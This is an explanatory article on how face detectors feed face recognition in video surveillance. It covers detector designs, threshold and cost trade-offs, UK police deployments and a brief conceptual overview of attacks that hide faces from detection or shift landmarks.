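# Face detection before face recognition in video surveillance, and what happens when detection fails or is attacked

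## From video frame to identity: the steps and their order

Face recognition in video surveillance automatically identifies people by their faces as they pass a camera. Police use it to look for wanted people in a crowd, and building owners use it to open doors for staff or members. In Britain, police may mount the camera on a van or lamppost, with signs nearby to inform the public, according to the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025). Computer Weekly reports that London's Metropolitan Police will have fixed face recognition cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, which officers will monitor remotely.

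These systems have two components. A face detector is a model that locates the faces in a frame without identifying them. A recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made earlier from the faces of known people. The detector runs first, and the recogniser works only on what the detector passes on, so a person whose face the detector misses stays unidentified however good the recogniser is.

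### Five seconds in front of the camera

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal described the system that South Wales Police was then trialling as having six stages, beginning with a watchlist, which is a set of images of people the police want to find. The South Wales watchlists contained images of between 400 and 800 people, mostly custody photographs. Before anyone walks past the camera, software converts each photograph into numbers, a step known as enrolment, which already requires face detection. In the Metropolitan Police's account of its system for searching recorded images, the software first detects the facial features in each reference photograph and then expresses them as numerical values.

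Suppose a woman walks past the camera and stays in view for five seconds. At 25 frames a second, the camera takes 125 still pictures of the street. Each picture is a grid of coloured pixels, and she is one of several people in it.

The face detector receives one frame and returns, for each face it finds, a box around the face, the positions of a few landmarks (points such as the eye centres) and a confidence score. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) describe a typical modern system in their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). It takes in a frame of 640 by 640 pixels and outputs, for each face, four numbers for the box and ten for the coordinates of five landmarks. The score comes from a neural network trained on pictures in which people have marked the faces. Whoever configures the system sets a detection threshold, and the detector reports only faces that score above it. In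 some of the 125 frames, it doesn't report the woman's face because she is looking down at her phone or a taller man is walking in front of her.

A detector processes each frame independently, so at this point the system has dozens of boxes and no information that they belong to the same person. A tracker joins the detections of the same moving face into a track. *Face Recognition From Video* (Barr, Bowyer and colleagues, 2012) explains that most trackers rely on a detector to find the face initially, then follow it by its appearance and motion, usually without scanning the whole of every later frame. A track establishes that this is the same face as a moment ago, but it doesn't identify the person.

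Software does not always follow a person through a clip as a single track. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017), a test of commercial prototypes by the US standards institute NIST, describes software that finds one person several times and treats each sighting separately, and software that wrongly merges several tracks into one. The number of faces scanned is therefore a poor measure of the number of people scanned. The South Wales system could scan 50 faces a second, but the Court of Appeal added that these were not necessarily 50 different people.

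Neighbouring frames in a track are nearly alike, and many are blurred or show the face from the side. The next step takes the whole track and selects the best crop (the rectangle of pixels around the face) from a moment when the face was large, sharp and turned towards the camera. Some systems instead combine information from many frames, and Barr and colleagues describe others that compare several crops separately and then add up the scores, take the highest, or let each crop cast a vote. Grother and colleagues tested the products in the NIST test as black boxes, and the suppliers kept their techniques secret, so it is not known which method those products used.

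Next, alignment takes the crop and the landmarks and rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks fall on standard positions, so that the eyes are always in the same place. In the system of Le Roux and colleagues, this produces a square of 112 by 112 pixels. So besides finding the face, the detector determines, through its landmarks, how the face is positioned in the picture the recogniser receives.

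The recogniser turns the aligned crop into a template (also called an embedding), a list of numbers used to compare faces. Le Roux and colleagues use templates of 512 numbers. Individual numbers don't correspond to tangible features such as the width of a nose. The recogniser is trained to produce similar templates from pictures of the same person and dissimilar templates from pictures of different people, and this carries over to people who were not in the training data. Watchlists are practical because adding a person requires only a photograph, not retraining. Templates have no common format. Grother and colleagues tested prototypes submitted in 2015 whose templates ranged from 128 bytes to more than 109,000, and concluded that the industry was far from agreeing on how to encode a face.

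Comparison receives the woman's template and all the enrolled ones, and returns a similarity score for each pair. A usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *a* and *b*, read as directions in a space of 512 dimensions:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. The system then compares the scores with a matching threshold to decide whether two faces count as the same person. This setting is different from the detection threshold, which the system uses to decide whether something counts as a face. The Court of Appeal noted that the manufacturer generally suggests a matching threshold and that most systems let the user change it.

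A score above the matching threshold produces an alert. In South Wales, a police officer then compared the street image with the watchlist image. If the officer thought they showed the same person, colleagues nearby could go and speak to that person. Otherwise, nothing further happened. The UK government's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* defines a "true alert" as one where the two images turn out to show the same person. A "confirmed true alert" requires that officers have engaged with that person and established who it is.

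For most passers-by none of this happens, because no score reaches the threshold. The software then deletes the template at once. The High Court described the same practice in London in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The London software also blurs the images of people without a match, and a trained operator monitors the live feed.

### Detection is not recognition

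News reports often use "facial recognition" for the whole chain, which obscures the difference between its parts. The detector finds any faces in the frame and marks where they are, and the recogniser then tries to identify them. A detector needs no watchlist, so it can work perfectly in a street full of strangers.

Person detection is the separate task of finding human bodies, which can be visible even when their faces are not. Grother and colleagues illustrate this with a press photograph of Bill Clinton in a crowd, which shows 13 people but facial skin on only seven. A person detector could in principle find all 13, while a face detector could find at most seven, and they doubt that all seven faces are recognisable. They also argue that the number of faces in a scene is partly a matter of definition, since nobody has settled whether a chin below a baseball cap and sunglasses should count.

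A liveness check (or antispoofing) tests whether the face belongs to a living person in front of the camera or to a printed photograph or a screen. In the pipeline of Le Roux and colleagues, the check comes between alignment and template creation, and a face that fails is not processed further. Their diagram shows an authentication system, where a person presents a face to gain something. The Court of Appeal's six stages for the South Wales street system (watchlist, image acquisition, face detection, feature extraction, comparison, matching) include no liveness check. The systems' purposes explain much of the difference, since someone might open a door by holding up another person's photograph, but a passer-by has little to gain from resembling a wanted person.

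### What a gate is

The face detector is the first gate in the chain, meaning the first stage whose output decides whether the next one runs. If it returns nothing for a person, the system creates no track, crop or template, makes no comparison and raises no alert, so the officer at the screen has no pair of images to review. As Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) write in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, recognition systems "cannot learn anything about faces that are impossible to detect".

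The scoring rule in the NIST test has the same structure. Suppose the software makes *K* templates of an enrolled person from one clip, and comparing them with her enrolled photograph gives the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ. Her result for the clip is

*S* = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ), and *S* = 0 if *K* = 0

and the system identifies her if *S* reaches the matching threshold *T*. An operator who worries about missing people can lower *T*, and some people with weak scores will then come up, along with more false matches. For a person with *K* = 0 no positive value of *T* makes any difference.

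A missed detection keeps a person out of the recognition step only if the detector fails the whole time she is in view. Losing one frame does little harm, because a single good detection can be enough for a template, and the detector had 125 chances to find the face of the woman with the phone. Even if it had missed her every time, an officer could still have found her by watching the camera feed, which South Wales Police kept for 31 days. But the live search would have had no data on her, and its output would have been the same as for a passer-by who is not on any list.

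A face that is detected but not recognised can still be identified by other means. Wilber and colleagues give the example of Facebook's photo tagging as it worked at the time. If the detector found a face that the recogniser could not identify, the site could ask the uploader's friends who it was, but there was generally no such prompt if the detector missed the face.

"Two-stage" is shorthand for the change from finding where a face is to working out whose it is. The term is slightly inaccurate because steps other than detection can also stop a face from going further. A tracker may drop a face that appears too briefly. A quality filter, which Le Roux and colleagues list as an optional module, may reject a crop as too dark or too blurred, and a liveness check may reject a living person by mistake. In each case the detector has found the face but no usable image of it reaches the recogniser,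 which is known as failure to acquire. The matching threshold also determines whether a human reviewer is involved, and the reviewer decides whether officers approach anyone. Not every system has two separate stages, since Barr and colleagues describe research systems that track and recognise a face in a single calculation.

### Watchlist search and access control

Watchlist search and access control use the same components for different purposes. Watchlist search compares everyone who passes with a list of wanted people, most of whom are absent. Access control admits a person only if their face matches an enrolled one. It may compare the face with one stored template, as when a traveller presents a passport at a gate, or with every stored template, as when a gym recognises members at the entrance without asking for a card.

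The two uses differ most in who turns up. Grother and colleagues point out that nearly everyone at the gymnasium door is a member, while in a crowded railway station almost nobody is on the list. The station's software has to correctly return "no match" for thousands of people for every one it should pick out.

Both uses can produce the same two basic errors. A miss occurs when an enrolled person passes the camera and the system does not identify them. A false match links a person to somebody else's template. Raising the matching threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

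The consequences of an error depend on how the system is used. A member whom the gymnasium camera misses finds the door closed and asks the staff for help. When a street camera misses a wanted man, usually nobody learns of the error. A false match at the gymnasium lets a stranger in, while one in the street can lead the police to stop the wrong person. In February 2024, near London Bridge, live facial recognition matched Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, to a watchlist image of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The High Court dismissed his challenge to the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024.

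Operators choose the threshold with these consequences in mind. For a station watchlist, Grother and colleagues recommend setting it so that trained reviewers can keep up with the alerts, which in practice means a high threshold. A gymnasium can set it lower and accept that an occasional non-member will get in. An aircraft boarding gate is also a form of access control, but it needs a stricter threshold than a gymnasium because a false match may put the wrong person on the plane.

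## How a face detector decides that something is a face

A face detector takes many rectangles from the frame and scores each one by how closely its pixels resemble the faces in its training pictures. In a street scene, nearly all of the rectangles contain wall, pavement or clothing, and detector designs differ mainly in how they reject these. Three designs, all still in use, show how the method has developed since 2001.

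### A chain of cheap tests

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a detector that ran at 15 frames a second on an ordinary processor of the time. It slides a square window across a greyscale picture, first at 24 by 24 pixels and then at larger sizes. Inside the window it measures contrasts by adding up the brightness in one rectangle and subtracting that of its neighbours. One contrast compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, since the eye region is often darker. Another compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

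A table of running totals makes these sums quick. Each entry *I* holds the sum of all pixels above and to the left of a point, so the sum inside any rectangle needs only the entries at its four corners:

sum = *I*(bottom right) + *I*(top left) − *I*(top right) − *I*(bottom left)

A 24-by-24 window allows more than 180,000 contrasts. A training procedure called AdaBoost picks useful ones one at a time, giving more weight at each step to the examples that the earlier picks misclassified. The finished detector has 6,061 contrasts in 38 stages. The first stage has one contrast, the second has ten, and later ones have more. The detector rejects a window as soon as it fails a stage. On a test set of 130 pictures with 507 faces, the detector examined about 75 million windows, using an average of ten contrasts for each.

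The weakness of a chain is that a real face has to pass every stage. If each of the 38 stages passes 99% of the faces that reach it, the whole chain passes only 68% of faces. At 99.9% per stage, it passes 96%. Viola and Jones therefore made the early stages very lenient. In one of their examples, a stage that uses two contrasts passes every face in the validation set, along with 40% of the non-faces.

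They also measured how the strictness of the final stages affects the results. At a strict setting, the detector found 76.1% of the faces and made 10 false detections. At a looser setting it found 91.4% with 50 false detections, and at a still looser one it found 93.9% with 167. The change from the second setting to the third gained about 13 faces and added 117 false detections.

Viola and Jones trained this detector only on upright faces seen from the front.

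### Three networks in sequence

MTCNN (multi-task cascaded convolutional networks) keeps the chain but replaces the brightness contrasts with neural networks, which learn from examples which patterns to look for. Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks*. The software first copies the frame at several sizes, so that a large face in the original appears small in one of the copies. A small, fast network scans the copies and proposes windows that might hold a face. A second, larger network rejects many of these and adjusts the position of the rest. A third network decides which of the remaining windows contain faces and outputs five landmarks: the two eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.

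Training needs a rule for when a window counts as a face, because most windows near a face contain only part of it. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues treated a window as a face if its IoU with a hand-drawn face box was above 0.65, and as a non-face if it was below 0.3. They used windows between 0.4 and 0.65 only to train the networks to shift badly placed boxes.

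In their landmark test, MTCNN found no face in 13 of the images, so the researchers cut out the centre of each one and fed it directly to the third network. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure landmark accuracy. A street system has nobody to do this, so if the detector misses a face in a frame, that face isn't passed on to recognition.

### One pass over a grid

RetinaFace and SCRFD have no chain. They lay a fixed set of candidate boxes over the frame and score all of them in a single run of one network. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *RetinaFace*, use five grids, from a fine one with a point every 4 pixels to a coarse one with a point every 64. Each point carries three square boxes of different sizes. For a frame of 640 by 640 pixels this gives

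3 × (160² + 80² + 40² + 20² + 10²) = 102,300 candidates

with sides from 16 to 406 pixels. Three quarters of them belong to the finest grid, which is there to catch tiny faces.

*Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) Introduces SCRFD, a leaner version of the same idea. SCRFD drops the finest grid and uses two boxes per point on three grids, giving 16,800 candidates for the same frame. The researchers also searched for the best way to divide the computation among the parts of the network, and most of it went to the early layers, which handle small faces.

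RetinaFace outputs a confidence score, five landmarks and a box for every candidate. It expresses the box as corrections to the candidate's position and size. The original version also estimates the three-dimensional shape of the face. SCRFD as published predicts only scores and boxes, but some of the released models also predict landmarks, according to a model list on Hugging Face.

The score comes from two numbers that the network calculates for each candidate, *z*(face) and *z*:

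score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z*(face) − *z*))

If the two are equal, the score is 0.5. If the face number is larger by 3, the score is 0.95. The score lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a reliable probability, and 0.9 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

### Four boxes and a threshold

Suppose a frame shows a woman facing the camera, a man further away with his head lowered, and a round lamp on a wall. Four of the thousands of candidates score high enough to consider. The scores are invented.

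| Box | Contents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | the woman's face | 0.96 |
| B | the woman's face, 10 pixels further right | 0.91 |
| C | the man's face | 0.45 |
| D | the lamp | 0.58 |

With a detection threshold of 0.5, the software discards C and keeps A, B and D. A and B mark the same face, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes such duplicates. The software takes the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If A and B are each 100 pixels square and share 9,000 pixels, they cover 11,000 pixels together, so their IoU is 0.82. This is above an overlap limit of 0.4, so the software deletes B. The detector then reports two faces, the woman (A) and the lamp (D).

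| Detection threshold | Boxes reported | Real faces missed | False faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | A, D | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | A, C, D | 0 | 1 |

The lamp scores higher than the man, so an operator cannot set a threshold that detects him without also sending the lamp to the recogniser.

The overlap limit, which is set separately, can also make the software discard a real face. If a second person stood close behind the woman, and their face box was the same size as hers and 40 pixels to the side, the two boxes would have an IoU of 0.43. The software would delete the box with the lower score, even if that score were 0.9. Deng and colleagues used a limit of 0.4 in their benchmark runs, but they merged the overlapping boxes by a vote instead of deleting them.

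Tests on real photographs show how much the detection threshold matters. Guo and colleagues argue that a working system needs a precision above 98%, meaning that more than 98 of every 100 reported boxes contain a real face, because false alarms are otherwise too frequent. They tested TinaFace, the most accurate detector they knew of, on the hard part of WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 photographs with nearly 400,000 marked faces. TinaFace's average precision, which combines the share of faces found with the share of reports that are correct, was 81.4% over all thresholds but only 53.9% over the thresholds that meet the 98% requirement.

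In *Multi-Face Detection and Recognition in Video Streams*, Alwan, Croock and Oglah (2025) compared four ready-made versions of the Viola-Jones detector on three short videos of people walking. One version made no false detections in any of the videos, but it found less than 7% of the faces in the first. Another found 81% of the faces in that video, but about a quarter of its detections were false.

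### Why some real faces score low

A small face has few pixels, and the detector often receives fewer than the camera recorded. When software shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, a face 48 pixels wide becomes 16 pixels wide, and an eye may be only two or three pixels across. SCRFD's smallest candidate box is also 16 pixels on each side. Guo and colleagues found that when pictures in the hard part of WIDER FACE are resized to 640 pixels on the longer side, 79% of the faces are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 52% are smaller than 16 by 16. TinaFace's average precision on the hard part fell from 93.0% with pictures up to 1,650 pixels long to 81.4% at 640.

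Part of the problem is training. Guo and colleagues changed how they cropped their training pictures so that the network trained on more small faces. This raised one small model's average precision on the hard faces from 67.3% to 74.5%, with no change to the network.

A turned or covered face lacks some of the patterns that raise the score. A profile view hides one eye, and a scarf hides the mouth. Blur weakens the edges, and darkness weakens the contrast. When Alwan and colleagues tested MTCNN, it found 98% and 97% of the faces in two of the videos but only 82% in the one with poor lighting. They also cite Mamieva and colleagues, who built a face detector by improving RetinaNet, a general object detector, and acknowledged that their detector had trouble with poor lighting and blurred frames.

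Yakovleva, Kovtunenko and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of face size and angle separately in *Face Detection for Video Surveillance-based Security System*, using computer-generated faces. They turned each head one degree at a time and recorded the average score. MTCNN's score stayed above 0.9 through almost the whole range from left profile to right profile, but when the head tilted up or down, it stayed above 0.9 only between −30 and 46 degrees. For a light version of RetinaFace, that range was −60 to 55 degrees. At least for these artificial heads, tilting made detection harder than turning did, which is a problem for a camera mounted above people who are looking at their phones.

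Their results for size are harder to interpret. MTCNN's average score passed 0.9 for faces of 45 by 45 pixels, while the light RetinaFace needed 63 by 63 and the smallest SCRFD model needed 140 by 140. But on the real photographs in WIDER FACE, the same SCRFD model does better than MTCNN. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the ranking differs because their pictures were artificial. They also did not normalise the pictures before giving them to the models, which may have hurt some models more than others. The small SCRFD model did detect some faces of 30 by 30 pixels, but with lower scores. If an engineer replaced one detector with another and left the threshold at 0.9, the system could miss most of the faces in the same scene.

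### Right box, wrong landmarks

The detection threshold applies only to the score. The landmarks are a separate output, and the software passes them on even if they are inaccurate. RetinaFace always produces ten landmark coordinates for a face, even when sunglasses cover the eyes or one eye is on the far side of the head.

Training makes such errors likely. Deng and colleagues sorted about 199,000 faces by how hard it was to mark their landmarks. For nearly half of them (about 94,000), a person could tell that there was a face only from its surroundings, such as the body below it, and couldn't place the landmarks. The network can therefore learn to give such faces a high score, but it has no correct landmarks to learn from. The standard for a correct box is also loose. In the usual test, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5, but an error of a few pixels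 at the eyes can tilt the crop.

Deng and colleagues counted a detector as failing on a face if the average error of its landmarks was more than 10% of the size of the face box. Of 18,500 faces from WIDER FACE, MTCNN failed on 26.3% and RetinaFace on 9.4%. The figures leave out the worst cases, because people had been able to mark the landmarks on all of these faces.

Better detection and alignment make recognition more accurate. When Deng and colleagues replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace and kept the recogniser's design the same, accuracy at matching frontal pictures with profile pictures rose from 98.37% to 99.49%, which cut errors by about two thirds. They also realigned the recogniser's training pictures with RetinaFace, so the gain doesn't come only from better crops at the moment of comparison.

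### Detectors in current use

SCRFD is common in recent open software. InsightFace, the group that developed it, uses it as the detector in its main packages, antelopev2 and buffalo_l, and offers commercial licences for both on its *Enterprise Face & Person AI* page. LocalAI, a program for running models on one's own computer, can detect faces with either SCRFD or another detector, YuNet, according to Hugging Face's *face detect gguf* page. In research, *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that finds visitors' faces with SCRFD, tracks and aligns them, and then identifies them. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) uses SCRFD's landmarks to crop and align faces.

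Older designs are still in use. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) names MTCNN and RetinaFace as leading approaches. *InfantFace* (2026), a study of detecting babies' faces in hospital, reports that newer models outperform MTCNN and that it is poorly suited to distant people, but that it remains a common baseline because it is simple. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) calls MTCNN the default for preparing that field's large collections of everyday pictures, and also mentions newer detectors built on transformers, the type of network behind language models.

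The Viola-Jones detector is still used on weak hardware. Alwan and colleagues ran it on one frame and used a tracker to follow the faces through the next 25. This combination was 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as a face-trained version of the general object detector YOLOv8. YOLOv8 was more accurate and found every face in two of the three videos.

Much less is publicly known about commercial products such as those in the NIST test, so the popularity of SCRFD in open software is weak evidence about which detector a police camera system in London uses.

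### What an attacker can change

An attacker can try to change three of the detector's results. One is the score of a real face. In a hiding attack, the attacker lowers this score below the detection threshold so that the face never reaches the recogniser. In the invented example, the woman's score would have to drop from 0.96 to below 0.5, while the man's is already too low without an attack. Distance, a lowered head or bad light reduces a face's score, so an attacker has to lower it less.

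A false-face attack raises the score of something that isn't a face above the threshold, as happened by accident with the lamp. The system then crops the object and makes a template from it.

A landmark-shift attack moves the detected landmarks while the face is still detected. The score can stay at 0.96 and the box in place, so the detection threshold does not stop the attack, and the recogniser receives a crop with the eyes in the wrong place.

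## Why systems look for faces first: the cost argument

Engineers put a face detector before the recogniser in a surveillance system mainly to save computing time. A recogniser makes a template from any rectangle of pixels it receives, even one showing a brick wall, so in principle a system could make a template from every window in the frame and compare them all with the watchlist. That would take far too much computation. But the detector has to search frame after frame, and in a modern system it may well use more computing time than the recogniser.

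### Three designs and their cost

The computing time for a stretch of video has three main parts, which are detection, template creation and comparison:

total = *F* · *d* + *K* · *t* + *K* · *N* · *c*

Here *F* is the number of frames the system processes, and *d* is the time to search one frame for faces. *K* is the number of templates the system makes, and *t* is the time to make each one. *N* is the number of enrolled templates on the list, and *c* is the time for one comparison. The formula leaves out tracking and the decoding of compressed video.

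Comparing two face templates takes little computation. If each template is 512 numbers scaled to length 1, the cosine takes 512 multiplications and 511 additions. Comparing one face with the 800 people on the largest South Wales watchlists therefore takes about 800,000 operations. Grother and colleagues likewise found that searching small lists is fast, while creating templates takes a lot of computation. Long lists also take up memory, because many systems load the whole list at once. A list of 100,000 people needs about 13 megabytes with the smallest templates in Grother's test and more than 10 gigabytes with the largest.

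Designs differ mostly in *K*. A system without a detector makes a template for every window. A system with a detector can make one for every detected face in every frame, so a person in view for 100 frames produces up to 100 templates. If the system also has a tracker, it can make one template per track, so the same person produces only one, or a few if the tracker loses her and finds her again.

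ROC (2019), a vendor of face recognition software, published a rule for sizing hardware that fits the design with a template for every face in every frame:

processor cores = faces in view × frames per second ÷ templates per second per core

In ROC's example, four cameras have at most ten faces in view between them, and one core makes four templates a second. The rule gives 60 cores if the system processes 24 frames a second, but only 13 if it processes five. It also sets a minimum of one core per camera feed.

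### NIST's timings from 2015

The NIST test of commercial prototypes, known as FIVE, measured some of these terms. Sixteen companies sent 36 algorithms to its final round in December 2015. Grother and colleagues ran them on seven collections of video, including a boarding gate, a sports arena and a transport terminus, and searched against as many as 48,000 enrolled people. The software ran on ordinary processors without graphics chips (GPUs), which speed up neural networks. The test is now more than ten years old, so its timings are out of date, but NIST measured all 36 algorithms the same way.

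On a single server core, the algorithms took between 0.06 and 1.49 seconds to make a template from a still photograph. The most accurate software took about 0.33 seconds. Video at 24 frames a second leaves 0.042 seconds per frame. Grother and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms could have kept up with live video on one core if it treated each frame as a still photograph.

NIST gave each algorithm a whole video clip, in which it found the faces, tracked them and returned one template per track. Only a small minority of the algorithms could process video in real time on one core. Many of the more accurate algorithms could handle one camera if they had all the cores of a server.

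Making one template per track can take more than one run of the recogniser. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Concept, Evaluation Plan, and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2014), a draft of the test's rules, allowed a template to contain several still-image templates or to combine information from many frames. Software that does this returns one template but may need as much computation as making dozens.

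The still-photograph times probably include face detection. Under the draft rules, the timed function received a whole photograph and had to return the positions of the eyes. It could also report that it had found no face, in which case that person could never be identified correctly. Timings on larger pictures also suggest that detection was included. When Grother and colleagues used pictures with the eyes 199 pixels apart on average instead of 118, one algorithm's time rose from 0.81 to 1.34 seconds. If the algorithm had started from a crop of fixed size, the larger pictures would have made little difference. Other algorithms hardly slowed down, and the published times do not separate detection from the other steps, so detection's share of the time is unknown.

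The test also gave developers little reason to make their software fast. The draft rules allowed 7.5 seconds per video frame, assuming five people in each. At 24 frames a second, that is three minutes of computing for every second of video. The final report says developers could use as much computing time as they thought necessary. A product built for live video might have been faster.

### One face in view for five seconds

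Suppose a woman is alone in front of a camera for five seconds at 24 frames a second, or 120 frames, and the watchlist has 800 people. For the design without a detector, the windows can be the 16,800 candidate boxes that SCRFD uses for a frame of 640 by 640 pixels. The table applies NIST's fastest and slowest template times to each design and leaves out detection time.

| Design | Templates | Time at 0.06 s each | Time at 1.49 s each | Comparisons |
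|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every window | 2,016,000 | 34 hours | 35 days | 1.6 billion |
| Every detected face in every frame | 120 | 7.2 seconds | 3 minutes | 96,000 |
| One per track | 1 | 0.06 seconds | 1.49 seconds | 800 |

With this software, the design without a detector is too slow, because even the fastest algorithm would need longer than the length of the clip to make a template in every frame. With one template per track, the slowest algorithm leaves 3.5 of the five seconds for detection, or 29 milliseconds per frame, and the fastest leaves 41 milliseconds per frame. The times in the table are somewhat too high, since NIST's figures probably already include detection.

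Recognisers have become much faster. Trueface, another vendor, lists times of 1.1 to 6 milliseconds to create one template with its TFV5_2, TFV6 and TFV7 models, depending on the model and the setup. These figures are Trueface's own, undated, and not comparable with NIST's single-core times. At 6 milliseconds each, 120 templates take 0.72 seconds, so a system can now create a template for each face in every frame, at least when few people are in view.

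Computing a template for every window is still too slow. A smaller Trueface model that processes 16 crops at once takes as little as 0.17 milliseconds per template. At that speed, 16,800 windows take 2.9 seconds, which comes to about 69 seconds of computing for each second of video.

This arithmetic assumes a separate run of the recogniser for every window, which isn't strictly necessary. Object detectors once had a similar problem. *A deep learning approach to building an intelligent video surveillance system* (Xu, 2020) describes how SPPnet shared computation between the regions of a picture and ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the earlier R-CNN, with similar accuracy. RetinaFace and SCRFD score all their candidate boxes in one run of a network. In principle, a network could also output a template for each box in the same run, and producing 16,800 templates might then take little more computation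 than producing one.

That would leave 1.6 billion comparisons for five seconds of video, nearly all of them between a wanted person and a piece of wall, pavement or clothing. The system can avoid these by first discarding the windows that don't contain a face. To do that, it has to score how face-like each window is, and the part of the network that calculates the score is a face detector.

### Is recognition the expensive part?

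Checking a single window for a face takes less computation than recognising a face, but detection does not necessarily take less overall. The detector searches every frame the system processes, including those with nobody in them, while the recogniser runs only when there is a face.

If the system makes a template for every detected face in every frame, detection costs more in total whenever

*d* > *f* · *t*

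where *f* is the average number of faces per frame. With one template per track, it costs more whenever

*d* > *K* · *t* / *F*

For one woman in 120 frames and a template time of 0.33 seconds, the second limit is 2.8 milliseconds per frame. With a template time of 6 milliseconds, the limit is 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

Real detectors can take much longer than that. Alwan and colleagues cite a detector by Mamieva and colleagues that processed 11.8 frames a second, or about 85 milliseconds per frame. At Trueface's slowest listed speed of 6 milliseconds per template, a frame would need more than 14 faces before template creation took longer than detection. With one template per track, the woman's five seconds would require 10.2 seconds for detection and 0.006 seconds for recognition. The two speeds come from different machines, so these figures show only the rough scale. With NIST's most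 accurate software, which took 0.33 seconds, template creation would take longer than detection even with one face per frame.

NIST also timed algorithms on clips without people, which contain no faces to recognise. MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology* reports that one algorithm took 23.9 seconds for a clip with no people, 40.0 seconds with one to three people and 62.0 seconds with four to seven. The article doesn't give the lengths of the clips. If they were equally long, processing that is needed even for an empty scene took up about 60% of the time with one to three people and 39% with four to seven.

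On the same assumption, each additional person added at least 3.7 seconds, although this algorithm could make a template from a still photograph in 0.81 seconds. It may have processed each face in several frames before returning a template. People who stay in view longer also take longer to process. Grother and colleagues found that processing took up to three times as long when passengers on a mock boarding bridge queued as when they walked freely.

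Xu found that face recognition with FaceNet, a widely used recogniser, took much less computation than object detection with Faster R-CNN. This is weaker evidence about face detectors, because Xu trained the object detector to find 32 kinds of object. Detectors also differ greatly in speed. In figures Xu collected, one version of Faster R-CNN took nearly 20 times as long as R-FCN, another object detector, and its average precision was two percentage points higher. Whether detection or recognition takes more computation therefore depends on the two models, the number of faces and how often the system makes a template.

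Leaving out the detector would still not reduce the total computation. The system would save *F* · *d* but would have to make or compare millions of templates. Because detection takes so much computation in total, engineers have a reason to reduce that computation, and the usual ways of doing so make missed faces more likely.

One saving is to shrink the frame, which makes small faces harder to detect, as Guo and colleagues' tests of TinaFace showed.

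Another way to reduce computation is to process fewer frames. Grother and colleagues found that processing time is roughly proportional to the frame rate, and that software could identify people at rates well below those of broadcast video. In one of their collections, the cameras recorded between 1.5 and 20 frames a second. At 1.5 frames a second, a woman who is in view for five seconds appears in seven or eight frames, compared with 120 at 24 frames a second, so the detector has far fewer chances to find her.

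A third approach is to run the detector only occasionally. Alwan and colleagues considered their detection step, two Viola-Jones detectors combined with a skin-tone filter, too heavy to run on every frame, so they used a tracker between detections. This was about 12 times as fast as their baseline, a plain Viola-Jones detector, but they warn that the system can miss new faces and lose people who move quickly. If a system ran its detector once a second, for example, someone who walked into view just after a detection frame could not be detected until the next one, almost a second later.

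### Detectors that report many faces

The detector also affects how much searching the system does, because it influences *K*, and every template is compared with the whole list. NIST explains in slides on its search tests that one video of two people leads to zero or more searches. If the detector finds neither person, there are none. If it also detects a face on a poster, or the tracker splits one person's path into several tracks, there are more than two. In the draft rules, Grother and Ngan accepted that software might reasonably return several templates for someone who disappears behind another person and comes back. NIST would then search each template separately.

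Grother and colleagues call detectors that report many faces "verbose" and note that they increase the computing time spent on searches. In one collection of 155 minutes of video, one company's software reported about 180,000 faces, while the most accurate software reported about 8,900. With 4,800 people enrolled, searching for every reported face would take 865 million comparisons instead of 43 million. The work of creating templates also grows in proportion to the number of reported faces. The first company's software took 0.68 seconds to make a template from a still photograph, so 180,000 templates would take 34 hours at that rate.

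The extra searches do not necessarily make the results worse. Grother and colleagues write that accuracy suffers only if the additional detections lead to more false matches, which happens when non-faces, small faces or poor images score high against people on the list. The software with 180,000 detections ranked the right person first more often than any other software did. They could not explain why it reported so many faces, and they suspect that the number of searches sometimes put the right person first by luck. Its lead disappeared at high matching thresholds, which a live watchlist needs.

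### Reasons other than cost

Even with unlimited computing power, a system would still need to locate faces. Recognisers work best on aligned crops, and alignment requires landmarks. A window from a regular grid may contain half a face, or a whole face in one corner. In tests by Deng and colleagues, replacing MTCNN with RetinaFace improved recognition, even though both detectors, unlike a grid, find whole faces.

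Pictures without a face can also cause false matches. A recogniser learns to tell people apart, but it has no output for "this is not a person". If it receives a picture of a wall, it still returns a template, which has some similarity to every template on the list. Across enough such pictures, some may score above the matching threshold.

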